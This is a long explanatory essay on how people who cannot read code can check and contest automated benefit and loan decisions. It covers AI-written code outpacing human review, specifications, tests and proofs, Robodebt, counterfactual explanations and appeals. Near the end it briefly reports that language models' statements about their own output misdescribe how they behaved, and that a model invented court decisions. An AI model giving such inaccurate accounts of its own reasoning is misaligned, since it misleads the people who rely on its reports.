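Adding the best case for lending to her might be an easy way to improve the letter. It could include the fact that she has worked full time since the gap in her income, which would show her where to begin her reply. But there is little evidence for this format, and a bank has an obvious reason to make the case for lending sound weak.

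### Proofs that a machine has checked

Some reasoning can be checked even if it isn't how the model reached its answer and lay readers can't follow it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models, many with machine-checked proofs. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Machine-checked proofs come close to the ideal of checkability. The written proof doesn't have to reflect how the model found the result, because its validity depends only on its steps.

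Very few people can follow research mathematics, so most readers have to rely on the checker's verdict instead of understanding the proof. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the theorem in the checker's formal language is the one stated in the manuscript. If a manuscript has no machine-checked proof, specialists have to read the argument, and doing this for 722 manuscripts would take many specialists. Readers who want to know why a theorem is true, or what else the method might prove, also need an exposition they can follow, and a list of valid steps may not provide one.

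The parts of a loan decision that have known answers, such as the courier's total income, could come with a similar certificate. She could rely on it without understanding how the program worked, as she does with the scales at a post office. But the certificate would still be valid if the bank's rule treated four months of illness as idleness, because the program checks only whether the bank followed its rule, not whether the rule is fair.

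## Code written by models for people who cannot read code

A certificate that a program followed the bank's rule means little unless somebody knows which rule the program contains. In the past somebody usually did, because a programmer had written the code and a colleague had read it before the bank used it. People who can't read code depended on those readers, mostly without knowing it. Language models now write more code than those readers can review.

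### More code, less reading

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (accepted into the main version of a program) in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. A newer figure comes from the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day that quarter as in 2024.

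Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so these figures also advertise its product. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a "contribution" or make clear how much of the code is used without human edits. Anthropic also concedes that outsiders haven't verified several of its metrics, and that counting lines overstates how much more its engineers achieve.

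The growth extends well beyond AI companies. On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, AI agents opened more than 40 per cent of pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging) in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese article on the same data, puts the agents' total for September at 110 million. Developers merged 90 per cent of the agents' requests within two weeks, against about 86 per cent of the others. In February, the agents' merge rate had been slightly lower than people's. The change could be due to better code or less careful review.

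*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on a mid-sized software company's records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
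| Lines changed in the median request | 35 | 61 |
| Requests that at least one other person reviewed (per cent) | 89 | 68 |
| Requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment (per cent) | 39 | 21 |
| Requests that an AI tool reviewed (per cent) | 19 | 84 |

People approved about another half of the requests without comment, and that share hardly changed. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that reversals and quick fixes miss many defects. If a program refused a benefit to people who were entitled to it, and those people assumed the refusal was right, neither measure would detect the error. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit what its developers could spend on it, so other firms may have changed less.

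At other companies, people seem to have kept reading the code and accepted the delay. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes research by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard on more than 700 software companies. After these companies introduced coding agents, they produced 30 per cent more lines of code, but changes took 49 per cent longer to be merged after submission. Reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often, and the companies did not complete significantly more tasks. The two studies suggest that a company can let review delay its new code or review less of it.

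*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code for AI research from 224 organisations. About 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate for requests with AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among those the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably because each runs many agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

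An extreme case is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory-handling mistakes. Sumner estimated that the rewrite would take a small team a full year, but Claude did it in 11 days, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at its fastest. Someone who read ten lines a minute for seven hours a day would need more than 120 working days just to read the original 535,496 lines of Zig.

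Sumner checked the output of the process for problems, but he did not rely on reading the code line by line. He ran the new version against Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million individual checks. Two other copies of Claude reviewed every piece of code. They saw only the change and had instructions to assume it was wrong, and they caught errors in code that had compiled and looked plausible. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral judge of the result. But Willison (2026), a software blogger, found the Rust version inside released copies of Anthropic's coding tool, apparently running on millions of devices.

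AI reviewers also miss bugs. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them in advance and missed the rest. The reviewer would still have been useful, because Anthropic's engineers had missed the bugs it would have caught.

Professional reviewers also rely on AI to understand code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 per cent of developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. They may therefore start from a model's description of code that a model wrote, much as a person who can't program would, but they can check that description against the code. One developer in the study would follow an AI comment to the line it referred to and form their own view, which a benefit claimant who can't read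 code is unable to do.

### A benefit rule and four ways to explain its code

Suppose a benefit is due for any month in which a person's income is under 1,500. A man earns 4,000 a month at a seaside hotel for six months of the year and nothing in the other six, so the benefits agency owes him six months' payments. But the agency had a language model write the program that decides claims, and the program averages income over the year.

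If x₁ to x₁₂ are his monthly incomes, the rule and the code differ as follows:

- **Rule:** pay for month m if xₘ < 1,500.
- **Code:** pay for all twelve months if (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₂) ÷ 12 < 1,500, and otherwise for none.

His income for the year is 24,000, which averages 2,000 a month, so the program refuses him for all twelve months. The program runs without an error message, and a busy reviewer might well approve it.

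Asking the model for simpler code might incur a legibility tax, and the hotel worker still couldn't read it. The agency could instead give him, or an adviser acting for him, a paraphrase of the code, its results on particular cases, a specification of what it is supposed to do, or a proof that it meets that specification, each of which would require him to trust something different.

### A paraphrase of the code

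The agency's website might explain that the program "checks whether your average income is under 1,500". This describes the code accurately and sounds right, because people often talk about monthly income as an average. To catch the error, the hotel worker would have to notice the word "average" and remember that the rule treats each month separately.

A paraphrase of code does not guarantee that the code is correct. If a model writes the paraphrase freely, it may describe what the code was meant to do instead of what it does, particularly if the programmer or another model left a note in the code such as "check monthly income". A website might then tell someone who cannot read code that the program looks at each month in turn when it doesn't, and that person would have no way to find out.

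A more reliable way is to derive the paraphrase from the code step by step. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that does this for spreadsheet users with little or no training in programming. A user types a request such as "create a new column with the year". Codex, an OpenAI model of that time, turns the request into Python code, and the system runs the code and shows the result. It then translates the code back into a list of plain instructions in a consistent format. The user never sees the Python, but can edit the instructions and send them back to the system.

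Liu and colleagues compared this with a version that gave people general advice on how to write requests. Twenty-four people each used one version, thinking aloud as they worked. Those who saw their requests translated back came to understand better what the system could do and how to ask for it. They also recovered better from its failures and felt more confident and in control.

For the hotel worker, such a translation might read: "Add up the income for all twelve months. Divide by 12. If the result is less than 1,500, mark every month as payable." He is much more likely to see the problem in the last instruction than in the phrase "average income." If he changed it to "for each month, if the income is less than 1,500, mark that month as payable" and ran it again, six months would appear.

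Liu and colleagues, though, wanted to teach people how to phrase requests, not to solve his problem, and they distinguish their instructions from an explanation of the code. Their study had only 24 participants, and greater confidence is a doubtful benefit for someone checking a decision, because people in the experiment by Palod and colleagues readily accepted wrong answers when they found the explanation helpful. A spreadsheet request may need three instructions, but a real benefits system might need thousands, and nobody would read them all. Somebody would have to summarise them, and the word "average" could reappear in the summary.

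### Results on concrete cases

The agency could publish a table of invented claimants, showing how many months the rule entitles each one to and how many the program would pay. The hotel worker could then see what the program does to people like him without having to understand it.

| Income over the year | Months owed | Months the program pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 every month | 12 | 12 |
| 1,600 every month | 0 | 0 |
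| 4,000 for six months, nothing for six | 6 | 0 |
| 2,600 for six months, 200 for six | 6 | 12 |

The third row is his own case, and it makes the error easy to see. The fourth shows that averaging can also lead to overpayment, because an income of 2,600 for half the year and 200 for the other half averages 1,400. An agency that later discovered the overpayment would probably want the money back.

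It matters who chooses the test cases. With only the first two rows, the program would look correct, because averaging makes no difference to people with steady incomes. Whoever writes the cases may well have a steady income and think of people in the same position. Seasonal workers, couriers and people who have been ill would be more likely to suggest a case that the program gets wrong.

A row in the table guarantees only that this version of the program gives this result for this person. If monthly incomes are whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, there are 10⁴⁸ possible combinations of income over a year, too many for any agency to list. But a few well-chosen rows can rule out the most likely misreadings of the rule. The hotel worker could try one claimant who earns exactly 1,500, to see whether the program treats "under" as "up to".

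The column of months owed has to come from someone who has read the rule. If the agency asks the model that wrote the code to fill it in, the model may average the income there too, and the two columns will match even though both are wrong. Sumner did not have this problem with Bun, because the tests already existed and the old version showed what the new one should do. An agency writing a program for a new benefit has nothing comparable. If the agency is instead replacing an old program that wrongly averages income, an exact copy will repeat the error, and comparing the two programs' results will not reveal it.

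### A specification

A specification defines what a program must do, but not how. For this benefit, it might be a single sentence: "For each calendar month, pay the benefit if the income the claimant received in that month was less than 1,500." The hotel worker can compare this with the law or ask an adviser to do so, and a member of parliament who voted for the benefit could object if it were wrong. But a correct specification is no evidence that the code follows it, and the code might still average the claimant's income.

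Even one sentence in ordinary language can contain an unstated choice. If the hotel pays September's wages on 3 October, the specification counts them in October, though the law may count them in September, when he did the work. A controlled language reduces such ambiguity by restricting words and grammar so that each sentence has one meaning and a computer can process it. Somebody still has to decide whether "income" means money received, and a computer will apply that decision exactly, even if it is wrong.

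Governments have been experimenting with official versions of their rules that a computer can run, an approach called "rules as code". Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed a programming language for this purpose, which they presented in *Catala* (2021). A programmer works through the law with a lawyer and writes each piece of code next to the passage it carries out. When they tried it on the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the official program. Catala makes the code easier for a lawyer working with a programmer to check. A family claiming the benefit still couldn't read it, but they need somebody to be able to check it, and before this lawyers mostly couldn't.

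Language models could speed up this work. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute, reports four experiments on the rules for food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. The models could help translate the rules into code, but they gave incomplete or wrong answers too often to work alone. They did better when given the relevant policy documents and a fixed structure to fill in, and the researchers wanted people who knew the programmes to stay in charge of checking. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these experiments are a poor guide to how often a current model would misread a rule. They are more useful for showing where human work is needed, since someone who knew the rules had to establish the right answers before anyone could score the models.

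### A proof that the code meets the specification

A proof covers all 10⁴⁸ years at once. A proof checker accepts it only if the code meets the specification for every possible set of incomes. The checker would reject any attempt to prove that the averaging code bases each month's payment on that month's income, because no valid proof of that exists. When a proof fails, some tools also produce a counterexample, which here could be a year much like the hotel worker's. If the code were proved to meet the specification, he could rely on it without knowing anyone who had read it, which makes proof attractive when models write more code than people can inspect.

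Checking the proof leaves the specification unchecked. A model that misread the rule when it wrote the code may misread it the same way when it writes the specification. It might write, "Pay the benefit for every month of a year in which average monthly income is less than 1,500." The averaging code meets this specification, so the checker would accept the proof, and the hotel worker would still get nothing.

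A proof also rests on assumptions about everything around the program, for example that the payroll data are right and that the other software the program uses behaves as its makers describe. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs, mostly where a proven part met an unproven one. Proof is still worthwhile, but an agency can't just announce that its program is "proven correct", because claimants need to know what it has proved and under which assumptions.

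People without expertise would probably do best to focus on the specification and the cases. They can judge both from what they know about the rule and their own lives, and a wrong specification usually produces at least one strange case. A proof could then show that the code meets the specification, which they can't check themselves.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government ran an automated averaging program nationwide, which people came to call Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The program used no language model, and its arithmetic was no harder than the hotel worker's.

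Australian benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight. According to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the scheme compared the income people had declared with the tax office's records, which did not show when in the year they had earned it. If the two didn't match and the person didn't provide payslips or other evidence, the system spread the recorded income evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one.

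A student might work full time from July, when the Australian tax year begins, to December, then live on benefits until the end of June and correctly declare no income. Averaging would assign half of her wages to the months when she earned nothing. She would appear to have hidden her earnings and would receive a demand for money she didn't owe. The same calculation would not harm someone who had a steady job all year.

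In 2021, a Federal Court judge approved a settlement and said the government had unlawfully claimed more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars in debts from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The error in Robodebt was officials' decision to use averaging, not the programming. The system did what they intended, so a proof that the code met their specification would have succeeded. Comparing that specification with the law would have revealed the problem, and government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A single table row showing the student's case would have revealed it to people who weren't lawyers.

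The people who received the demands could have supplied that row, since they knew when they had worked. But the scheme made them prove it, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier, and the early letters did not explain clearly what the system would do if they couldn't. In 2017, a tribunal member ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, and it kept averaging other people's incomes until 2019. By then some people understood the error but had no way to make the department stop.

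### Building software without reading it

The agency's own staff may be no more able to read the code than the hotel worker. A caseworker who has never written a program can now describe one to a model and have it running within hours. Programmers call this "vibe coding" when the person pays little attention to the code.

For *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), Ahmed Fawzy, Amjed Tahir and Kelly Blincoe collected 518 first-hand accounts of vibe coding from 101 blog posts, videos and similar sources. People liked the speed and often had something working almost at once, though most thought the code was flawed. Many skipped testing, trusted the output without checking it, or asked the AI that had written the code to check it. Fawzy and colleagues worry about people who can build a product but can't repair it when it fails. People who publish accounts of their projects may not be typical, and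 the study can't show how often such software goes wrong. But it suggests that people won't necessarily write a table of test cases just because they can.

A caseworker who tests her program on three colleagues with steady salaries will find that it works. If the hotel worker complains, she can tell him what she asked for, and she can get the model to describe the code it wrote, though that description may be wrong. Neither explains why he was refused. The school district in Houston was in a similar position with the software it had bought, except that a company had presumably understood that software.

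People who can program also learn less about code when a model writes it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 mostly junior software engineers completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Those with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could have been due to chance.

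Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better in the quiz than those who had it write everything. But the engineers chose how to use it, so the more curious ones might have done better anyway. The quiz also came straight after a short task, so it can't show what happens to a team that works this way for a year. One Anthropic employee gives an idea of that in the company's own article, writing that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

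Other evidence is more reassuring. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble changing code that others had written with AI than code written without it. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now roughly as good as their own, judging it partly by whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. So models may well produce code that a trained reader could follow, but the hotel worker would benefit only if the company gave such a reader time to go through it.

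### Bridges and medicines

People use many things that could harm them without understanding how they work. They drive over bridges without checking the steel and take tablets without knowing any chemistry, so it is fair to ask why they should need to understand code.

The comparison with a bridge works well for a tool such as Bun. People who use programs that run on Bun have no more need to read its code than drivers have to read a bridge's drawings. Bun's own users mostly agree on what it should do, and they notice and complain when it crashes, so a fault that affects many of them is unlikely to stay hidden for long. In one respect code is easier to trust than a bridge, because Sumner could run his million checks after every change, while nobody can load a bridge until it collapses a million times before opening it.

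Errors in a benefits program can go unnoticed. If the program wrongly refuses one claimant in twenty, the other nineteen have no complaint, and the one refused may believe that he earned too much. Medicine has a similar problem, because a patient can't easily tell a side effect from bad luck. Clinical trials address it by comparing people who took the drug with people who didn't. An agency could also check for errors across a group, by taking a random sample of refusals and having someone work out each one by hand from the eligibility rule.

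Approval also lasts longer for a medicine than for a program. A tablet keeps its formula after a regulator licenses it, but an agency can change its program at any time, and a model makes changes easier. The program an inspector certified in March may no longer be in use by April. The agency would have to rerun the cases after each change, which is easy, and have a person review the specification whenever the law changed.

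The comparison is weakest when people disagree about what a system should do. Everyone agrees that a bridge should stay up, but people are entitled to argue about who should get money from a benefits program, even if its code is faultless. Robodebt would have passed any inspection that checked only whether the system worked as its designers intended. Inspectors, outside audits and liability for faulty software can protect the hotel worker from many errors he will never see, but he can't dispute the rule itself unless someone has told him what it is.

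Patients don't have to take everything on trust either, because a leaflet in the box lists what the tablet is for, how much to take and which effects to look out for. They can also report a rash without being able to explain it. A benefits agency could similarly print the rule on the refusal letter, with the income it had recorded for each month and the months it had decided not to pay. The hotel worker would see six months with a recorded income of zero, each marked as refused.

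## From understanding to challenge: what an affected person needs from an explanation

A refusal letter that lists six months without income lets the hotel worker see the agency's mistake. To get his money, he still has to reach somebody who can correct it. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge an output and have it reconsidered. It depends on the explanation, but also on the appeals procedure, the deadline and the powers of whoever reads the appeal.

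### Why understanding is not enough, and not always needed

Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 100 people. Half of them can tell from the letter that the refusal is wrong, 40 per cent of those appeal, and the reviewer corrects three-quarters of the decisions that reach her:

100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 15

Fifteen people get their money. If the letter were clear enough for everyone to spot the mistake, the number would rise to 30, and the other 70 would still go without. If the agency had no appeals procedure, nobody would be paid, however good the letter was.

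People who know they are right can still fail to appeal. A 14-day deadline might pass while the hotel worker waits for wage records from a hotel that has closed for the winter. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites a study by Myers West of people who tried to challenge content moderation on social media. They complained of unclear instructions and unanswered appeals, and they could not reach a human being. An appeal that reaches a person achieves little if that person can only repeat the original decision.

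Whether the affected person has to understand the decision depends partly on how the appeal works. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes four possible procedures and finds European data protection law unclear about which it requires. A human reviewer could decide the case afresh, ignoring the algorithm, or could decide after considering both the algorithm's assessment and the objections to it. Alternatively, the algorithm could decide again, either after a reviewer has checked the data and the processing or with no human involved.

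If a caseworker starts afresh with the benefit rule and the wage records, the hotel worker can win even if nobody knows that the program averaged his income. In the other procedures, somebody needs to know which figure or inference to dispute, because the same program will produce the same refusal from the same data.

That somebody can be an adviser, an ombudsman or a regulator. A regulator who found the averaging error in a sample of refusals could make the agency repay people who had never complained. But representatives often lack facts that only the affected person knows. A debt adviser may know that the bank's model penalises gaps in income, but not that the courier was in hospital during hers. So the courier still needs to know enough about the decision to realise that her operation is worth mentioning.

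### What different people need to know

*Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) recommends designing an explanation around the people who will read it and what they want to do. Designers often start with a technique and look for a use afterwards. The paper lists six goals: validity, trust, fairness, privacy, learning and support, and recourse (the ability to act against an outcome). A developer may want to find faults in the system, and a policymaker may want to know how often it is right. An auditor may look at how it treats different groups or handles personal data. A doctor may want to understand why it recommends a treatment, while someone refused a loan may want to appeal.

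Bell and colleagues' main example is a system that Portugal's national employment agency uses to predict who will remain unemployed for a year or more. Job counsellors see whether the system rates a person as low, medium or high risk, and which factors most raised or lowered the rating. They use this to choose help such as retraining. The designers prepared explanations for several groups but did not consider the unemployed people themselves. Someone rated low risk might well want to appeal, because a higher rating could bring better help. The explanations made the counsellors more confident but, according to research that Bell and colleagues cite, made their decisions somewhat worse.

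Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) give a more detailed list in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, where "actionability" means whether an explanation supports practical action. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers online, for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose a drug dose for a hospital patient, and the teachers imagined using one to place pupils in courses. The interviewers showed each participant a mock-up screen whose buttons did nothing, and asked what the buttons should do, what information would help and what the participant would do with that information.

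From 737 quotations, the researchers derived 12 categories of information and 60 actions. The table shows the categories under the catalogue's four themes, with each theme adapted to the courier's case.

| Theme | Information the doctors and teachers wanted | What the courier might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Which variables affected it; how other inputs would change it | Did the four months without income lower my score? |
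| How the model was made | How it works and how accurate it is; its makers' assumptions; the source of its data | Did anyone test it on self-employed people? |
| The setting | Trusted outside sources; the qualifications of makers and users; other users' experiences; who else takes part in the decision | Where can I read the bank's lending rules, and who applied them? |
| Accountability | How to get help or report a problem; consequences for the user; consequences for other people | Where do I appeal, and when will I hear back? |

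People most often asked for outside material for comparison, such as medical guidelines or teaching standards. Information about how to get help led to more real-world actions than any other kind of information. One teacher said she would lose faith in the system if a correction took a semester, because she had to place her pupils now. Another, told that the model was 95 per cent accurate, asked what happened to the other 5 per cent.

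Thirteen of the 60 actions, such as opening a patient's record, take place within the system, and 17, such as phoning a pharmacist, take place outside it. The other 30 are mental, such as comparing the output with what one already knows. In the interviews, the researchers counted 2,190 mental actions, compared with 200 inside the system and 270 outside it. Some of the mental ones are hardly actions. A doctor who said he would trust the system more admitted that this was "not an active verb". A developer who counts extra trust as an action can call an explanation actionable even though nobody does anything differently.

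The catalogue also covers only what professionals want. The researchers did not interview patients or pupils, who bore the consequences in both scenarios. A doctor who distrusts a recommended dose can prescribe another one, but a patient has to persuade the doctor. Mansi and colleagues call their work formative, and the questions in the table's last column would need testing with people who have been refused something.

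### The smallest change that would reverse a decision

Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation should help the affected person understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a different result next time. They propose counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone earning 30,000 pounds and tells her that she would have got it with an income of 45,000. The bank can tell her this without explaining how its model works internally.

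Let x be the applicant's details, f the model and y′ the result she wanted. The counterfactual x′ is the set of details closest to hers that would have produced that result:

minimise d(x, x′) such that f(x′) = y′

In practice, Wachter and colleagues have a computer minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The squared term is a penalty for missing the desired result, and the computer raises λ, the weight on that penalty, until x′ comes close enough. They measure distance by adding up the changes to each detail k:

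d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical applicant is from the median. Dividing by it puts pounds and months on a common scale. This distance also tends to produce answers that are easier to read because they change only one or two details.

Suppose the bank scores applicants as follows and lends to anyone with at least 420 points:

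score = 400 + 10 × income − 40 × debt − 20 × gap

Income and debt are in thousands of pounds, and the gap is the number of months without income. The courier earned 14,000 pounds last year, owes 3,000 and has a gap of four months. Her score is 400 + 140 − 120 − 80 = 340, which is 80 points short. If the MAD is 8,000 pounds for income, 2,000 pounds for debt and one month for the gap, these are the single changes that would get her the loan:

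| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises from 14,000 to 22,000 pounds | 420 | 1 |
| Debt falls from 3,000 to 1,000 pounds | 420 | 1 |
| Gap falls from four months to none | 420 | 4 |

The bank could truthfully write, "If your income had been 22,000 pounds instead of 14,000, we would have offered you the loan." She can act on this short statement without knowing the formula. She also learns which income the bank used, so she can correct it if it is wrong. Wachter and colleagues consider guiding people to check their own data in this way an important use of counterfactuals.

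### When a true counterfactual misleads

To raise her income by 8,000 pounds, the courier would have to make more deliveries than her old van can manage, which is why she wanted the loan. She might have to sell the van to pay off 2,000 pounds of debt, and then she couldn't work. The two pieces of advice conflict, but the distance measure ranks them equally. An extra 4,000 pounds of income combined with 1,000 pounds less debt is just as close, and so are countless other combinations. Which one she sees could depend on where the computer starts its search.

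Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would at least show her that she has a choice. The bank would still decide which to include, and it might prefer the ones that bring in the most repayments on existing loans.

She cannot make the remaining change in the table, because she can't undo her operation. The calculation also treats the gap as independent of her income. If she had worked those four months at her usual rate, she would have earned about 21,000 pounds and scored 490. Wachter and colleagues accept that their method ignores such connections, but argue that an accurate causal model would be very hard to build and explain.

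A poor choice of distance can make the advice absurd. Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. With one measure of distance, a student would have needed an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, to get an average prediction. Dividing by the MAD fixed this, and the advice for the same student was then to get a higher exam score.

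If the courier's letter lists only things she can change, it tells her how to satisfy the bank's rule but leaves out the part of the rule that penalised her for being ill. Bell and colleagues point out that someone refused a loan because of age can't use that explanation to get a different result. But a fact that a person can't change may be the one she has the best reason to dispute. The letter may have to separate advice for her next application from grounds for challenging this refusal.

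A counterfactual can also leave out an unlawful ground. Suppose the 400 points at the start of the formula apply only to women, and men start with 480. A man with the courier's income, debt and gap would score exactly 420 and get the loan. Every row of her table would still be true, but none would show the 80-point difference. If the bank's software never varies an applicant's sex, perhaps because the bank wouldn't advise anyone to change it, the counterfactuals it produces will not reveal the discrimination.

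Something similar happened with the law students. In the final version of the experiment, the counterfactuals for two black students changed their race to white and raised their exam score, while those for three white students changed only the exam score. A white student reading his own explanation would have had no sign that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

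### Experiments on explanations, review and appeal

Researchers have mostly tested these safeguards by asking people how fair a process seems. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) gave 267 people a loan-decision scenario and varied whether it included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Explanations improved people's view of the information they received, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. Based on a finding of this kind, *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) suggests that having a human overseer may not be enough.

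People seem to care who hears an appeal. *Fair and Responsible AI* cites research on organisations in which people thought an appeal was less fair when the original decision-maker judged it than when somebody new did. It also cites an experiment in which a group divided something among its members, and being able to correct or appeal the division made the outcome seem fairer. The two findings are compatible, because a new reviewer who can reverse the decision offers more than a person who watches the system. A bank that wanted its process to seem fair would probably do better to pay for independent appeals than to have an employee approve each score.

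The style of an explanation may matter less than its designers hope. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek et al., 2018) reports three experiments on how just people found algorithmic decisions. Explanation style affected their judgments mainly when the same person saw several styles. When people saw one style repeatedly, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect. The courier will receive one letter in one style, so experiments that let people compare styles may exaggerate how much the style affects her.

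More explanation can even reduce trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software agents that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions, and found that full explanations of what an agent did made people trust it less than no explanation did, although the system deserved their trust. Contrastive explanations, which give the reason the agent did one thing instead of another, produced more trust than full ones, but people did not consistently prefer them. They may help only if the alternative is one the reader had in mind. If the courier wants to know why the bank didn't offer her a smaller loan, an explanation of why it didn't offer the full amount won't help her.

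An explanation can also raise trust without containing any information. Psychologists call such explanations placebic. In a well-known experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, asking to jump the queue for a photocopier "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as giving a real reason when the favour was small. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes several studies that found similar effects with software. In one, by Eiband and colleagues, a system that recommended healthy choices gained as much trust from empty explanations as from real ones.

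Shymanski and colleagues tested whether satisfaction shows that people have learned anything. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to claim Social Security, the US state pension. Each participant practised on ten cases and saw the correct age after each one. A third also received useful explanations, another third received explanations with no new information, and the rest received none. Everyone then did ten more cases without help, earning a bonus that shrank by a quarter for each year they were off.

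People who read the useful explanations earned larger bonuses than those who read the empty ones or received none. Their errors were smaller than those of people who read the empty explanations, but not clearly smaller than those of people who received no explanation (p = 0.07). The empty explanations brought no measurable benefit, but people rated them just as satisfying as the useful ones. The type of explanation accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in errors.

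Two of the earlier studies suggest that the effect of an empty explanation depends on its apparent source. In one, an empty explanation increased trust when people thought it came from a human, but not when they thought it came from a machine. In the other, it made human moderators of online content seem less biased, but not AI moderators. A meaningless reason could therefore make the courier less suspicious if a loan officer signed it than if it came from the scoring system.

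These experiments provide little evidence about whether appeals succeed. Participants in a scenario study judge the offer of an appeal, which might reassure them just as much if the bank went on to reject every appeal. To learn whether a safeguard works, researchers would need to know which decisions were wrong and count how many the bank reversed.

### Help from a language model

People who have been refused something also want help contesting the refusal. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examines what people want when a public body uses AI to make decisions about them. Participants asked for help making sense of the decision, support in challenging it, and a proper account of who was responsible.

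A language model can provide some of this help. Fight Health Insurance, an American service, uses language models to draft appeals against refused medical claims. For the courier, a model could explain what "debt-service ratio" means, find the deadline in the letter and turn her hospital dates into a clear objection. She or an adviser can check each of these against documents. Letting the model supply legal grounds is riskier, because language models can invent them. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers who had submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

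If the courier asks the bank's own model why it refused her, she may not get a real explanation. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) calls the statements that language models make about their own output "exoplanations", because they look like explanations but do not accurately explain how the model behaved. The paper argues that a system should not present them as explanations to users who expect real ones. The courier could reasonably ask the bank to confirm or withdraw such a statement, but she would be unwise to base her appeal on it alone.

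If a thousand applicants send better-drafted appeals and the bank still has two reviewers, each appeal will wait longer or get less attention. The bank might have another model read them, but then the applicants would again need a way to reach a person.

### Representatives as readers

An explanation of one decision cannot show that a bank treats a whole group badly. Suppose 200 members of a couriers' union applied for loans, and 60 of them had a gap in their income because of illness. The bank refused 45 of those 60 (75 per cent) and 35 of the other 140 (25 per cent). Each refused member may have a letter that truthfully mentions income or debt, so only someone who sees all the cases together can notice the difference.

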